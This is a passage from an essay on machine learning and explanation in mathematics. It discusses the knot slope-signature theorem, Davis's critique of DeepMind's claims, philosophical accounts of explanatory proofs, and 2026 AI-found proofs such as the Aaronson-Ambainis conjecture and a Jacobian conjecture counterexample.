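- inj(*K*), the injectivity radius, measures how cramped that space is. Around any point outside the tube, a ball can grow only so far before it wraps around and meets itself. The injectivity radius is the size it can reach where there is least room. It is never more than 1.82.
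- *c* is one fixed number for all hyperbolic knots. The calculated examples show that it must be at least 0.234, and the team suspects that 0.3 is enough.

Twisting strands together many times creates a very short loop in the space around the knot, which makes the injectivity radius small. Halving the radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large, so the twisted knots no longer break the rule. For most knots the radius isn't particularly small.

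The proof has three main steps. The mathematicians first divide the space outside the tube into tetrahedra. The smaller the injectivity radius inj(*K*), the smaller the tetrahedra have to be, and their number is at most a fixed multiple of vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³. The radius is cubed because the volume of a small ball grows with the cube of its radius.

Next they build a surface whose edge lies on the tube. The edge follows the longitude but also winds round the tube *n* times, where *n* is the even number closest to the natural slope. The surface crosses each tetrahedron at most once, so the number of tetrahedra limits how complicated the surface can be.

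Finally they use a formula that Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland had already proved, which gives the signature from any surface bounded by the knot:

signature = contribution from loops on the surface + *n*/2

The loops can't contribute much if the surface is simple. Twice the signature is therefore close to *n*, which is close to the slope.

This explains why the slope and signature of a knot are related. The slope measures how much the edge of a simple surface has to wind, and half of that winding goes into the signature. But the constant in the proof is above 8.9, about 30 times the 0.3 that the examples suggest, so nobody has yet explained why the two quantities agree as closely as they do.

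A second theorem explains the exceptions by replacing the injectivity radius with a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. Twisting an even number of parallel strands changes the slope and twice the signature by about the same amount, but when the number of strands is odd, the difference between them grows.

### How much the network contributed

DeepMind (2021) credits attribution with guiding Lackenby to the natural slope. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) considers such claims exaggerated. He divides the knot project into 11 steps and finds that machine learning mattered in only two: showing that the geometry predicts the signature, and narrowing the inputs to three. People chose the measurements, defined the slope, anticipated the counterexamples and proved the theorem.

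He also thinks that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Neural networks are most useful when there are many low-level inputs, such as pixels, and no small group of them determines the answer. This problem had nearly three million examples, a simple formula and about a dozen inputs, three of which mattered.

He is probably right, although the simplest method, linear regression, would have given λ almost no weight. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature but the same λ, so λ is uncorrelated with the signature in a balanced collection of knots. A method that allowed inputs to interact would have detected that λ matters, and many such methods are older and simpler than neural networks.

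Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". Teachers help students see why an idea makes sense, and no teacher would do this by reporting that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of millions of examples. In his view, the mathematicians got useful advice about which features mattered, but not intuition. He doesn't question the theorem's value. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) is closer to the team's view, arguing that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. In the knot project, however, people decided for themselves where counterexamples might lie.

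The attribution deserves slightly more credit than Davis gives it. A dozen measurements can form 220 different groups of three, and the attribution picked out the right one. The injectivity radius and the short loops also ranked fairly high, and both appear in the theorems.

Davis was more impressed by the other project in the same *Nature* paper, which was about ways of rearranging a list. Mathematicians associate each suitable pair of arrangements with a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and a polynomial. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 points, too many for anyone to understand by inspection.

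Attribution showed that a network predicting the polynomials relied unusually often on certain lines in the graph, which the team had not expected. This led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts, and they proved that a formula based on one such split gives the polynomial. Every split of this kind worked in the roughly three million cases they checked, but they could not prove that this is always true. A proof would have settled the conjecture. Davis accepts that simpler statistics would not have been enough here.

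### Proofs that explain and proofs that only prove

The knot theorem needs no experiment because its proof covers every hyperbolic knot. In the heatwave case, researchers still had to find out whether the upper air behaves as the meteorologists proposed.

But a proof that something is true may not show why it is true. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, illustrates this with the sums of odd numbers: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and in general the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One proof uses induction. The claim holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for *n*, adding the next odd number gives

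*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

so it also holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every number. This is valid, but it gives little idea why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares.

The other proof uses dots. It starts with a single dot. Adding three more along two sides and the corner makes a two-by-two square, and adding five more in the same way makes a three-by-three square. Each odd number is exactly the number of dots in the border needed to enlarge the square, and most people feel that they see why the rule holds.

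Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a *characterizing property*, one that distinguishes an object from others in its family. Varying that property should also give a proof of a related result. The dots pass this test. If each new row is one dot longer than the last, the dots form half a rectangle instead of a square, which shows that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is half of 4 × 5.

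Philosophers have found many faults with Steiner's theory. Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, point out that Steiner never defines a "family". Hafner and Mancosu, in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, describe an explanatory proof that the theory can't account for, and add that some mathematical explanations aren't proofs. Marc Lange argues that people can tell whether a proof explains its result without checking what else they could prove in the same way.

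Lange also argues that induction never explains. If the proof above is explanatory, the case *n* = 1 helps to explain the case *n* = 5. But somebody could equally well start the proof at 5 and work both up and down, and then the case *n* = 5 would help to explain the case *n* = 1, yet two facts can't explain each other. Alan Baker replies that the second proof may explain less than the first, because it needs separate arguments for the two directions.

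Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos hold that a proof is explanatory when it produces understanding in the reader, so the same proof could explain a theorem to an expert but not to a student. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. This would be odd if they wanted only certainty, and it counts against the view of a few philosophers that proofs don't explain anything.

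On most of these accounts, the knot proof seems at least partly explanatory. A reader can see where the factor of two and the cube come from. The proof also supports a mathematical version of Woodward's test. Joachim Frans and Erik Weber suggest asking which imaginary changes to a figure would make a theorem fail. Twisting the strands is a change of this kind, and mathematicians can calculate how it affects both quantities.

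### When a machine supplies the proof

Mengaldo left the "why" to human reasoning, at least until artificial general intelligence arrives, though he said generative AI might help. The knot project fits this division of labour well, since a network helped to find the pattern and people proved the theorem. In 2026, however, AI systems began to prove major open results themselves.

One was a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need, but typically only when the input has a special pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to show that reductions this large are impossible for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

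They turned this into a question about polynomials. A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the input, with values between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

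Flipping the fourth bit always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping the first changes *f* by 0.2, but only when the second bit is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

The conjecture was that if the polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, find the most influential remaining one, and repeat until the rest hardly mattered. This would let it estimate the quantum computer's answer without needing exponentially more looks at the bits.

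The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four computer scientists, who had proved a special case that August, then studied the proof. They told PSI that it brings together several lines of earlier work "in a rather magical way", and they wrote an exposition for other experts.

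Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had understood it. So he had very good justification for believing his own conjecture, but didn't yet know why it was true.

The second example disproved a conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another. It says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never does so with distant points either, and another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map found with the AI model Claude Fable that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

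first = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

second = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

third = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A standard calculation shows that the map keeps neighbouring points apart. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) soon confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

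The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the map to work, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, which makes the map at first sight a "massive miracle".

Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it so that as little as possible seemed miraculous. It begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The same cubic can arise in three ways:

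(*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6) = (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3) = (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2)

So multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But suppose we know roughly which pair we started with, and its linear and quadratic factors don't share a root. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. With a suitable rule for scaling the factors, two different pairs that are close enough together never give the same cubic.

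This is the behaviour that the conjecture ruled out. The remaining task is to find a three-dimensional family of pairs that polynomials can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one kind of family works, but he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

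None of this explains how Fable arrived at the map. It may have used the same geometry or something quite different, and the mathematical explanation would be equally good either way.

In both examples, people still had to work out why the result holds, and they did so fairly quickly, which may not be typical. OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural construction.

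Whether such a proof already explains its theorem depends on the account of explanation. On Steiner's account, it could be explanatory before anyone reads it, because explanation depends on how the proof works. For Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, it explains nothing until somebody understands it. On either view, mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true still have to study the proof.

AI can do some of that work. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main claims about one part of the proof, and it put them together from statements scattered through the paper. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations. A future model might write the whole explanation better than a person would. People would still have to study it to understand the theorem, just as students have to study explanations that their teachers already understand.

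People also posed both of these conjectures and decided they were worth settling. Machines could take over some of that work too, but they can't decide for people whether an explanation is satisfying. Tao, for example, would still like a better reason why the last step works, even though his calculation proves that it does.

Mengaldo was writing about the natural and applied sciences, where a proof is not enough. An AI system could suggest why warm upper air leads to heatwaves in Indochina and prove that the effect follows from the equations of a climate model. Scientists would still have to check that the atmosphere behaves as those equations describe.
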